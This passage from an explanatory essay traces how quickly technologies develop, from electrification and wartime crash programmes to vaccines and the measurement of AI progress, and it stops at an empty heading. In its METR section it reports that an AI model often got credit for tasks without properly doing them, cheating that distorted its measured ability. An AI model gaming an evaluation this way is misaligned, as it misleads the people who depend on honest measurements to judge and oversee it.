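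The table also shows a weakness in the simplest version of David's argument. The electric share rose slightly more between 1909 and 1919 than in the 1920s, yet productivity hardly grew in the earlier decade. David's answer is that unit drive mattered most and spread later. Nobody collected full figures on unit drive, but Devine's figures provide indirect evidence for this timing. The power capacity of factory machinery per unit of capital fell slightly between 1909 and 1919, then rose by more than a third by 1929. The spread of unit drive should have produced such a rise, since it needed far more motor capacity.

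Higher wages, as well as electricity, helped speed up productivity growth in manufacturing. David and Wright point out that war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. Relative to other prices, hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. This suggests a common cause, but it could be either electricity or higher wages, since both affected nearly all of them.

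In an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *What was 19th and early 20th century TFP?* (2016), Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer disagree that electricity explains why the gains were so widespread. Factory-level evidence is more favourable to David. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) studied plants in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Better-run factories may have been quicker to buy motors, so the study also followed the same textile factories over time to separate the effect of electricity from lasting differences between factories. It found large gains, and attributed much of the delay elsewhere to a lack of finance and infrastructure.

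Britain's manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, and the country built most of its national electricity grid between 1929 and 1933. The timing fits David's account, although growth rose much less than in the United States.

### Were the 1930s the most progressive decade of the American century?

The economist Alexander Field argues that productivity grew even faster during the Great Depression than in the 1920s. He compares 1929 with 1941 to limit the effect of idle factories on measured total factor productivity. John Kendrick's earlier comparison ended in 1937, when 14.3% of the workforce was unemployed, and made productivity growth look slower in the 1930s than in the 1920s. By 1941 unemployment had fallen to 9.9%, and the United States had done only a small part of its wartime military spending.

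| Period | TFP growth per year outside farming, from Kendrick's data |
|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 2.02% |
| 1929–1941 | 2.31% |
| 1941–1948 | 1.29% |

The gains came from a wider range of industries than before. Manufacturing supplied 83% of TFP growth outside farming in the 1920s but only 48% in the Depression years, according to Field's *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (2006). TFP growth in electric utilities more than doubled, to 5.6% a year, and in railways it rose from 1.6% to 2.9%. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), Field gives three main causes: factories finished switching to electric power, governments built roads, bridges and dams, and companies did more research. The number of people working in industrial research rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 27,777 in 1940, despite mass unemployment.

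Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer covered more industries and allowed better for workers' skills, and found that the 1930s did not have the fastest TFP growth of the century. Gordon's later estimates also show faster growth in another period, at 1.13% a year in 1950–64 against 1.05% in 1928–50. His result depends on the assumption that businesses kept old buildings and machines in use for longer during the Depression and the war. If so, they used more capital than the standard figures record, which leaves less growth to count as TFP. Field replies that old machines probably did less work each year, so Gordon's correction may be too large.

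The evidence that productivity grew quickly through the Depression is much stronger than the evidence that no other period matched it. In Kendrick's data, productivity grew about as much in the twelve years after 1929 as it would have in 14 years at the rate of the 1920s. Field estimated in a 2026 article that growth in 1929–41 was higher, at almost 3% a year, but which period ranks first depends on adjustments of a few tenths of a percentage point. Record productivity growth also wouldn't mean that the main inventions were new, since factories were still completing a change that had begun in the 1880s.

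### From invention to measured growth

Electric power went through four steps, which partly overlapped:

1. *Invention:* Edison's power stations opened in the early 1880s, and a factory probably first used an electric motor in 1883.
2. *Falling cost:* electricity began to get cheaper rapidly around 1902, about twenty years later.
3. *Reorganisation:* some factories adopted unit drive around 1900, but it became the usual method only in the 1920s, about twenty years after prices began to fall quickly.
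4. *Measured growth:* manufacturing productivity surged from 1919, in the same decade as the reorganisation and about 36 years after the first factory motor.

Steam took longer, and high costs delayed it more than reorganisation did. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam made little difference to British productivity growth until after 1830, about sixty years later. Devine notes that switching from water to steam power did not require anything like the same redesign of factories.

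Computing followed part of the same pattern as electricity. Computing power became cheaper almost as soon as the microprocessor appeared in 1971, a much shorter wait than for electricity. But companies often added personal computers to their existing systems without changing how people worked, and used many of them only as terminals for a central mainframe. David compares this with group drive, in which factories added electric motors but kept their shafts. American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the microprocessor appeared and more than 40 years after businesses bought their first computers.

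The surge lasted only about ten years in Gordon's figures, and it was smaller than the one in the 1920s. Field found in 2003 that the gains were concentrated in computers, software and telecommunications, whereas factory productivity in the 1920s had improved almost everywhere. David had warned in 2000 that the precedent of electrification could explain a delay but could not guarantee a later boom or predict its timing.

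## How much have wars, emergencies and imitation shortened development?

Electric motors took about forty years to transform American factories, and most owners had good reasons to wait. Wars and epidemics give governments reason to hurry. The best-known results are the atomic bomb, wartime penicillin and the COVID-19 vaccines, but how much time each programme saved depends on the date chosen as the start of development.

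| Programme | From the underlying discovery | From the start of the full effort | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 6½ years (fission, December 1938) | 2½ years (December 1942) | Britain's bomb took 5¾ years from the decision to build it |
| Mass-produced penicillin | about 16 years (1928) | 3 years (June 1941) | No close equivalent |
| COVID-19 vaccine | about 15 years (modified messenger RNA, 2005) | 11 months (January 2020) | Mumps vaccine, about 4 years |

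### The atomic bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938, and the Manhattan Project tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The American work was small for the first half of that time. The government's first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000, according to Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010). In May 1941 scientific reviewers still expected no bomb before 1945. The work sped up after a British report that summer estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. President Roosevelt approved full-scale factories at the end of 1942.

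Nobody had built an atomic bomb before the Manhattan Project, so there is no normal duration to compare it with. The closest comparison is Britain's own programme. British scientists had worked at every Manhattan Project site and knew that a bomb was possible, but Britain had far less money and took from January 1947 to October 1952 to build and test one. By that comparison, the Americans went a little over twice as fast.

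The hard part was making the explosive material. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which had to come from a nuclear reactor. By May 1942 there were five candidate methods, three for separating uranium and two using different reactor designs (Gross and Sampat, *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, 2020). Nobody knew which would work on a large scale, so the government paid for all five.

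Suppose there are four methods, each of which takes three years to try and has an independent 40% chance of working. Trying all four at once gives an 87% chance of success after three years. Trying them one at a time gives the same chance but could take twelve years. The parallel approach is more wasteful, though, because it always pays for four methods, while someone who works through them in turn and stops at the first success tries about 2.2 on average.

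The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge and the heavy-water reactor, and the remaining uranium methods all fell short. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, then connected them in a chain instead of choosing one. Thermal diffusion, which an earlier committee had rejected in 1940, enriched the uranium slightly, and other plants enriched it further. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes the management researchers Sylvain Lenfle and Christoph Loch on this unplanned combination, which was possible only because the project had kept working on several methods.

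Groves also started later steps before earlier ones had finished. He told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium plant on 1 December 1942. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first controlled chain reaction the next day, in a reactor so weak that it would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

Engineers normally build a small pilot plant to find the faults in a process, but the electromagnetic uranium plant went straight to full size. Its vacuum tanks leaked, its magnets short-circuited, and Groves had to shut down the first unit in December 1943. According to Gosling, the first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Skipping the pilot plant saved less time than planned.

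By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran most other American wartime research, spent about $536 million.

Money and urgency did not speed up the basic physics that led from the discovery of the neutron in 1932 to that of fission. An all-out effort to build a bomb also had to begin early enough. Popp, de Klerk and Reed estimate that Germany, where Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission, might have made a few plutonium bombs, but only if it had begun such an effort by about the middle of 1940. The bomb was thousands of years ahead of the old trend in explosives, but the crash programme probably brought it forward by only years or perhaps decades, because physicists in several countries already understood fission.

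### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but he could not purify the active substance. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) describes the next decade as one without progress towards a usable drug. A team at Oxford University took up the problem in 1939 and treated its first patient, a policeman, in February 1941. He improved within a day, but the supply ran out and he died.

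British drug companies were too busy with war work to help, so two of the Oxford scientists flew to the United States in June 1941. Over the next three years, American researchers made several improvements:

- They fed the mould on corn steep liquor, a cheap waste product of starch-making.
- They found a strain on a mouldy cantaloupe that produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's.
- They grew the mould throughout deep, stirred tanks with air bubbling through them, instead of in shallow dishes.

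The table uses the production figures that Gross and Sampat report, and their rule that one patient needed about a million units.

| Month | Units produced | Patients this could treat |
|---|---|---|
| June 1943 | 425 million | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion | nearly 650,000 |

Output rose about 275-fold in the first of those years. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than a dollar. Gaynes writes that there was enough for the Allied forces by September 1943, but output that June was 425 treatments, which makes this hard to believe. Enough for an army more likely arrived in 1944.

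The government contributed to natural penicillin mainly by coordinating the work. It persuaded reluctant companies to take part, passed results between them, protected them from antitrust action and found them scarce equipment. Private companies paid nearly three quarters of the $30 million cost of the new plants.

The government put more of its own research effort into a rival plan to make penicillin chemically rather than grow it from mould. Its scientific leaders expected synthesis to be cheaper and easier, and some chemists promised results within months. They failed, and the chemist John Sheehan completed a practical synthesis only in 1957. The two efforts make an unusually close comparison because they had the same urgency, the same sponsors and many of the same companies. The emergency shortened the work of growing more mould, which engineers could improve step by step, but it did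 not produce the new chemistry that synthesis required.

The crash programme also saved less time than had been lost through earlier neglect of penicillin. French scientists identified the active part of an early antibacterial drug in 1935, and within two years, in peacetime, companies were selling several related drugs, the sulfa drugs. Penicillin was harder to make, but the small Oxford team needed only about two years to get from reading Fleming's paper to treating a patient. Someone could perhaps have done much of that work in the early 1930s.

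### Did the Second World War speed up technology as a whole?

In 1946 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had housed the main American radar laboratory, said that five years of wartime work had advanced the field by 25 years, a speed-up factor of five (quoted in Gross and Sampat, *America, Jump-Started*, 2023). MIT was judging its own work, and the quoted claim does not state the normal rate of progress it assumes. But radar did change very quickly. It hardly featured in American military plans at the start of the war, and by 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth.

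A similar claim about malaria shows why such figures need care, since research can speed up without soon producing a new treatment. By one account, research on the disease advanced more in a single wartime year than in the previous ten. Scientists tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. But soldiers in 1944 still relied on atabrine, which companies had sold before the war. The useful wartime finding was that it was safe and effective at the right dose. The best new drug, chloroquine, became very important after the war but arrived too late for the fighting.

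The longer-term effects on invention were large. Gross and Sampat collected the records of more than 2,200 OSRD contracts and compared "clusters", meaning one type of technology in one American county. Before 1940, patenting had followed similar trends in heavily and lightly funded clusters. By 1970, relative to their earlier levels, the most heavily funded clusters produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than those with no OSRD patents. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the radar laboratory, patenting in computers and communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and by 1965 was more than ten times its pre-war level.

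Some of this gain may reflect losses elsewhere. If an engineer moved from Ohio to Massachusetts, the gap between the two would widen even if the country produced no extra inventions. Gross and Sampat acknowledge this, but they also found that American patenting pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded, which suggests that the country as a whole gained, at least in those fields.

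Medicine followed a similar path. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, by the same two economists, found mixed results during the war and much larger effects later. Decades later, there was still about 60% more research in the new subjects the wartime programme had supported than there would have been without it, according to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*.

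Manufacturing followed a very different path. Field, who argued that productivity grew rapidly during the Great Depression, finds that manufacturing productivity then fell during the war. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) estimates that manufacturing TFP grew 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941 and shrank 1.40% a year from 1941 to 1948. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) estimates a steeper fall during the fighting, of 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. The table converts these rates into levels.

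| Manufacturing TFP, 1941 = 100 | 1945 | 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Field's estimates | 82 | 91 |
| If growth had continued at the 1929–41 rate | 113 | 124 |

Field accepts that shipyards and aircraft plants got faster with every unit they built. But factories had to stop making goods they knew well and start making unfamiliar ones, while materials such as rubber ran short. Workers then learned to build a particular bomber, and those lessons lost most of their value when its production ended.

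The wartime figures are uncertain because statisticians must compare products that were never sold in an ordinary market. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, there was no inflation in bomber prices, but if it was worth only two, much of the increase was inflation and real output was lower than it seemed. Field therefore relies mainly on comparing 1941 with 1948, when factories were mostly making civilian goods. Robert Gordon remains unconvinced. The 33-point gap in the 1948 column is also less certain than the fall itself, because the rapid growth of the 1930s might have slowed anyway.

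The findings on patents and factories can both be right. OSRD concentrated good scientists on a few problems, and some of the resulting technologies kept improving for decades. But mobilisation disrupted a much larger part of the economy, and munitions took up about 40% of manufacturing in 1944. The war sped up progress in radar and antibiotics while slowing it in many other industries.

### COVID-19 vaccines

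Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Vaccines more often take over a decade, and the previous record was about four years, for mumps. Maurice Hilleman of the drug company Merck collected the mumps virus from his sick daughter in 1963, and American regulators approved his vaccine in 1967, according to the Simons Foundation's *Scabs and failure springboards for a history making vaccine* (2021).

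The Pfizer vaccine reached emergency authorisation in Britain about 4.5 times as fast as the mumps vaccine reached full approval. It did not receive full American approval until August 2021, 19 months after the genome appeared. Measured to full approval, it was about two and a half times as fast as the mumps vaccine.

The American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days of seeing the genome, and on 16 March it announced that it had given a first dose to a volunteer. Nearly all the remaining time went on testing and manufacture, so a faster method of design would have saved very little time.

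Companies and governments shortened these later stages in three main ways:

- *Overlapping trials.* A company usually finishes a small safety trial, studies the results and raises money before it starts a larger one. Exemplars in Global Health's *What the world learned from the speedy development of the COVID vaccine* credits much of the speed to cutting the waits between these phases.
- *Manufacturing in advance.* Companies made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments took on much of the risk by paying early.
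- *Several vaccines at once.* Some bets failed. The German company CureVac had years of experience with the same technology, but its first COVID-19 vaccine was only about 48% effective and never reached the market.

The pandemic itself also sped up vaccine trials, because a trial can't show that a vaccine works until enough people in the comparison group fall ill. Pfizer's main trial had about 43,000 participants and based its final result on 170 cases. If the virus had been spreading half as fast, those cases would have taken about twice as long to appear. A vaccine for a rare disease would not get this advantage, however well funded it was.

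Other steps could not go faster. Participants needed two doses, three or four weeks apart, and American regulators wanted at least half of them to have two months of follow-up after the second. Extra staff could not make immune systems respond sooner or side effects appear earlier. These steps are serial bottlenecks, which must wait for earlier steps and cannot be shortened by adding workers.

Much of the science was also ready. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs cells to make the spike protein on the surface of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to modify mRNA so that the body would tolerate it better, which won them a Nobel Prize in 2023. CureVac began testing an mRNA rabies vaccine in volunteers in 2013, according to Science News' *How COVID-19 vaccines were made so quickly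 without cutting corners*. Research on related coronaviruses had also shown that the spike was a good target and how to hold it in the right shape.

The earlier mRNA work had been slow, and New Atlas notes that regulators had not approved any mRNA treatment by 2019. If the new virus had appeared in 2005, the same money would probably not have produced an mRNA vaccine in eleven months. The emergency made the last stage of development several times faster, but the full history of mRNA research is a fairly ordinary one of slow progress followed by a fast finish.

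### Why copying is faster than inventing

Countries can also progress faster by adopting what others have already developed. Economists call this catch-up growth. The World Bank's *World Development Report 1991* compared how long different countries took to double their output per person.

| Country | Period | Years to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1780–1838 | 58 | 1.2% |
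| United States | 1839–1886 | 47 | 1.5% |
| Japan | 1885–1919 | 34 | 2.1% |
| South Korea | 1966–1977 | 11 | 6.5% |
| China | 1977–1987 | 10 | 7.2% |

Income per person in the richest economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900, a rate that doubles it in 35 years. South Korea doubled its income per person in 11 years, about three times as fast. The contrast with Britain may be greater than the table shows, because Crafts's later estimates of British growth are lower than the table's.

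A country that copies technology can skip much of the work of developing it, because it knows which technologies succeeded and can avoid those that failed. It can buy machines, hire foreign engineers and start with the latest version. South Korea began building its first large modern steelworks at Pohang in 1970 with Japanese money, equipment and training, and the plant was making steel by 1973. Korean engineers didn't have to repeat the century of experiments that had produced modern steelmaking. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies an average of about 45 years after their invention, so a poor country also has a large stock of inventions it has not yet adopted.

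East Asian countries grew partly through better technology, but also because they saved and invested heavily, sent more people to work and kept children in school for longer. Economists disagree about how much each of these mattered, as the two very different estimates of TFP growth in Singapore show.

The table also includes only countries that succeeded. Many poor countries had access to the same foreign inventions and grew slowly or not at all, so access is not enough without the schools, companies and government to use them.

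Copying a technology isn't always faster than inventing it. Soviet spies obtained detailed plans of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union started an all-out programme after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. It tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949. The Americans had needed only two and a half years from approving full-scale plants to their first test. Soviet scientists avoided many mistakes by using the plans, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors in a country devastated by war.

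Catch-up growth also slows as a country runs out of things to copy. Japan grew very fast in the 1950s and 1960s, but by Philippon's measure its yearly productivity gains since 1991 have been less than half their earlier size. The shrinking doubling times in the table show that the gap between the leading countries and the rest had become large and that a country could close it quickly, so they are not evidence that the world's technology was accelerating.

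### Where money bought little time

In December 1971 President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in six years, without adjusting for inflation. But the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

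The extra research helped doctors learn to cure most cases of childhood leukaemia and testicular cancer, and later drugs drew on what biologists discovered in those years. But cancer is hundreds of diseases with different causes, and in 1971 nobody understood how normal cells become cancerous. Researchers had no equivalent of penicillin, which already worked and only had to be produced in larger quantities.

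HIV is a closer comparison to COVID-19, because researchers also sought a vaccine against a single known virus. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years. Forty years and many billions of dollars later, there was still no licensed vaccine. Most people's immune systems clear the coronavirus, so vaccine designers knew what kind of response to aim for, but almost nobody clears HIV, which mutates quickly and hides inside the immune cells that should fight it.

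Fusion power is a less clear case. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, within two decades. In December 2022 a laboratory first got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had put into the fuel, but the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction released. ITER, a large international fusion experiment, was originally scheduled to start operating in 2016 and is now scheduled to begin research in 2034.

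Supporters of fusion reply that governments never really tried to hurry. An American plan from 1976 estimated that the fastest useful programme could have a demonstration reactor by about 1990, and that spending at the existing level might never produce one. Actual spending soon fell well below what the faster plans required. Decades of moderate funding did not bring quick success, but we cannot tell from this what a Manhattan Project would have achieved. The plan's estimate is weak evidence, since researchers did not yet know how hard it would be to control the hot gas inside a reactor.

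### What the successes had in common

The fast programmes began with a principle that scientists already understood or an effect they had already seen. Physicists had split uranium before anyone planned a bomb factory, and penicillin had cured infections in mice before American companies tried to mass-produce it. Gross and Sampat note that OSRD mostly had no time for exploratory research and had to use existing science. The money paid for engineering, testing and production, where people can try several approaches at once or begin one step before finishing another.

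Success was also easy to recognise. A bomb exploded, a patient recovered, or a vaccinated group had fewer infections than an unvaccinated one. Managers could therefore see which methods to drop and which to expand. Governments were also ready to pay for failures, because a delay would have been worse than a useless factory.

OSRD had other advantages that are harder to reproduce. The American economy was running at full capacity, far from the fighting. The scientific community was small enough for its leaders to know who the best people were. The military was usually the only customer, so nobody had to persuade millions of buyers to change their habits. Researchers also faced fewer rules, and some tested treatments on prisoners in ways that were questionable even then. Gross and Sampat doubt that the same approach would suit a problem such as climate change, which involves many different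 users.

Crash programmes also depend on people and materials from elsewhere. The radar laboratory recruited physicists from universities across the country, and the Manhattan Project borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make up for a copper shortage. A government can do this for a few urgent projects, but it can't speed up every field by taking scientists from the others. Speeding them all up at once would require more researchers, and even then it would take time to build reactors and see how patients respond.

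## Is progress in AI itself speeding up?

Public measures suggest that AI has improved roughly one and a half to two times as fast since about 2024 as it did before. Internal figures from one company, Anthropic, show a further speed-up of about two times since October 2025, and AI that helps with AI research may have caused most of it. Nearly all this evidence comes from tasks that a computer can mark, and AI remains weaker at work that is hard to check.

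### How METR measures time horizons

AI models soon answer nearly every question on a test correctly, and nobody can compare those scores with scores on the harder test that replaces it. METR avoids this problem by placing every task on a single scale, the time a skilled person takes to complete it. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the first version of METR's measure combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take people a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours.

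METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
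4. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

Here k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate, and the horizon depends heavily on the rate chosen. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours but an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

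The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for the task, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

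Unlike ordinary work, the tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have answers that a computer can mark. The people METR times are new to each task, so a "two-hour" task might take much less for someone who already knows the project. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks never require working with other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

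### Have the doubling times got shorter?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic one, so doubling times showed no sign of shrinking at that point. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a new estimate in November. The last column of the table uses the seven-month trend as the reference rate.

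| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Years of progress per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold | 1 |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.6 |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 2.4 |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.9 |

A year of progress at the November rate therefore equals nearly two years at the older rate. But the table exaggerates how steadily the doubling time has fallen, because METR changed the tasks and the later estimates cover shorter periods. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original tasks and 131 on the revised ones. Most of that difference arose because METR re-scored models it had already tested. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

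The original tasks also gave a doubling time of 109 days (3.6 months) for models since 2024, matching the November 2026 figure. This looks more like a single shift to a faster exponential trend around 2024 than continuing acceleration, although the two estimates come from different sets of tasks.

METR has also struggled to find enough long tasks. In the January 2026 set, 31 of the 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. Five tasks in the whole set were 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that estimates of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 61 hours.

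Cheating made the problem worse. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often got credit for tasks without properly doing them. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it ignored them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about 16 months of progress at the November rate. For the November update, METR added longer and harder tasks, on which public models reached up to 27 hours.

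The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that makes every task look twice as long moves the whole trend up without making it steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways that allowed for uncertain human times. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, whose shorter times would make those tasks look easier than they are and hide some of the progress.

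### Work that is harder to check

AI companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can easily check them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks of that kind and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies.

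METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside AI companies to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated what AI can do in real research. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, less than a thirtieth of the length implied by extrapolating from benchmark scores. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew slowly between June and October 2026.

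The same OpenAI data also show rapid progress on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimated success rates for agents working on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had on tasks of two to four hours in March. So the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time at least doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents now complete long tasks more often but still fail at many short ones. The comparison assumes that researchers gave agents similar work in both months, but researchers may have given them harder work as they improved.

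### Capability scores and prices

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index works somewhat like Elo ratings in chess. Each model gets a score and each test gets a difficulty, and the difference between them predicts how well the model does on that test. Since different models take overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no test in common. In December 2025 Epoch estimated that the best scores had risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. That roughly agrees with the time-horizon data on the date and size of the speed-up.

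But the index, like an Elo scale, has no natural unit, so whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale chosen. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Naam reports that ECI rose by about five points with each doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The two measures therefore tend to agree about acceleration, but only because both treat each doubling of task length as the same amount of progress.

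Prices have a natural unit, so their rate of decline can be compared across technologies. "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The table compares this rate with figures from Kurzweil, David and Nordhaus for other technologies.

| Technology | Time to become 13 times cheaper |
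|---|---|
| AI at a given test score | 1 year |
| Computing power, 2005–2023 | about 5 years |
| Electricity in the United States, at the 1912–1920 rate | about 24 years |
| Light, in hours of work, at the 1920–1990 rate | about 57 years |

The AI figure is an average of very different results. On a doctoral-level science test, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, or at least 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

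These prices show that AI is improving very fast, but not that its progress is accelerating, because a steady 13-fold fall every year is a constant exponential rate. They also track the cost of abilities AI already has, which can fall quickly even if the best models stop improving.

### More spending or faster discovery?

Effective compute grows partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. Spending can explain much of this progress, but not necessarily any acceleration. Computing power that grows fourfold every year adds the same percentage growth each year, so progress speeds up only if computing power starts to grow faster or algorithms start to improve faster.

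Spending on compute has grown fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's compute spending is rising about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. These sums also pay for running models for customers, so they don't directly measure research.

Researchers disagree about whether extra inputs explain the recent acceleration. METR examined Anthropic's internal records and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Both findings may be right, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and small experiments. Redwood Research looked instead at the cost of running the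 AI on each task. Time horizons still doubled about every three months under strict limits on that cost, so the trend is not simply a result of paying for longer attempts.

### The software feedback loop

AI could create a faster version of Kremer's loop between people and ideas. If AI systems can do AI research, better software lets a company run more of these systems, or better ones, on the chips it already owns, and these systems can improve the software further.

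Whether this loop accelerates depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. It accelerates if each doubling of research input more than doubles the software's performance. Researchers call the number of doublings in performance per doubling of research input *r*, so r must be above 1. In the idea production function used by Nicholas Bloom's team of economists, r equals λ ÷ β. With λ set to 1, their estimates imply an r of about 5 for computer chips and about a third for the whole American economy.

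The table shows what happens if AI does all the research, λ is 1, and the first doubling of software performance takes 12 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

If r is 2, growth is hyperbolic until the software approaches some limit. If r is 0.5, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

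Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) used a central estimate of 1.2 for r in AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It also assumed that full automation of AI research would at first make software progress about eight times faster, give or take a factor of four. With further assumptions about how far software could improve, it concluded that automation would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, with a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

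Even if r is below 1, full automation could bring a burst of progress, because a company would suddenly have far more researchers, but the burst would then fade. An r above 1 matters mainly because the speed-up factor would keep rising.

The estimates of r are weak because research effort and software performance have both grown fairly smoothly for years, which makes it hard to tell how performance depends on effort. AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a two-month training run holds up the work that depends on its result, however many researchers there are. If experiments limit progress more than ideas do, extra researchers will add less than the simple loop implies.

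### How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

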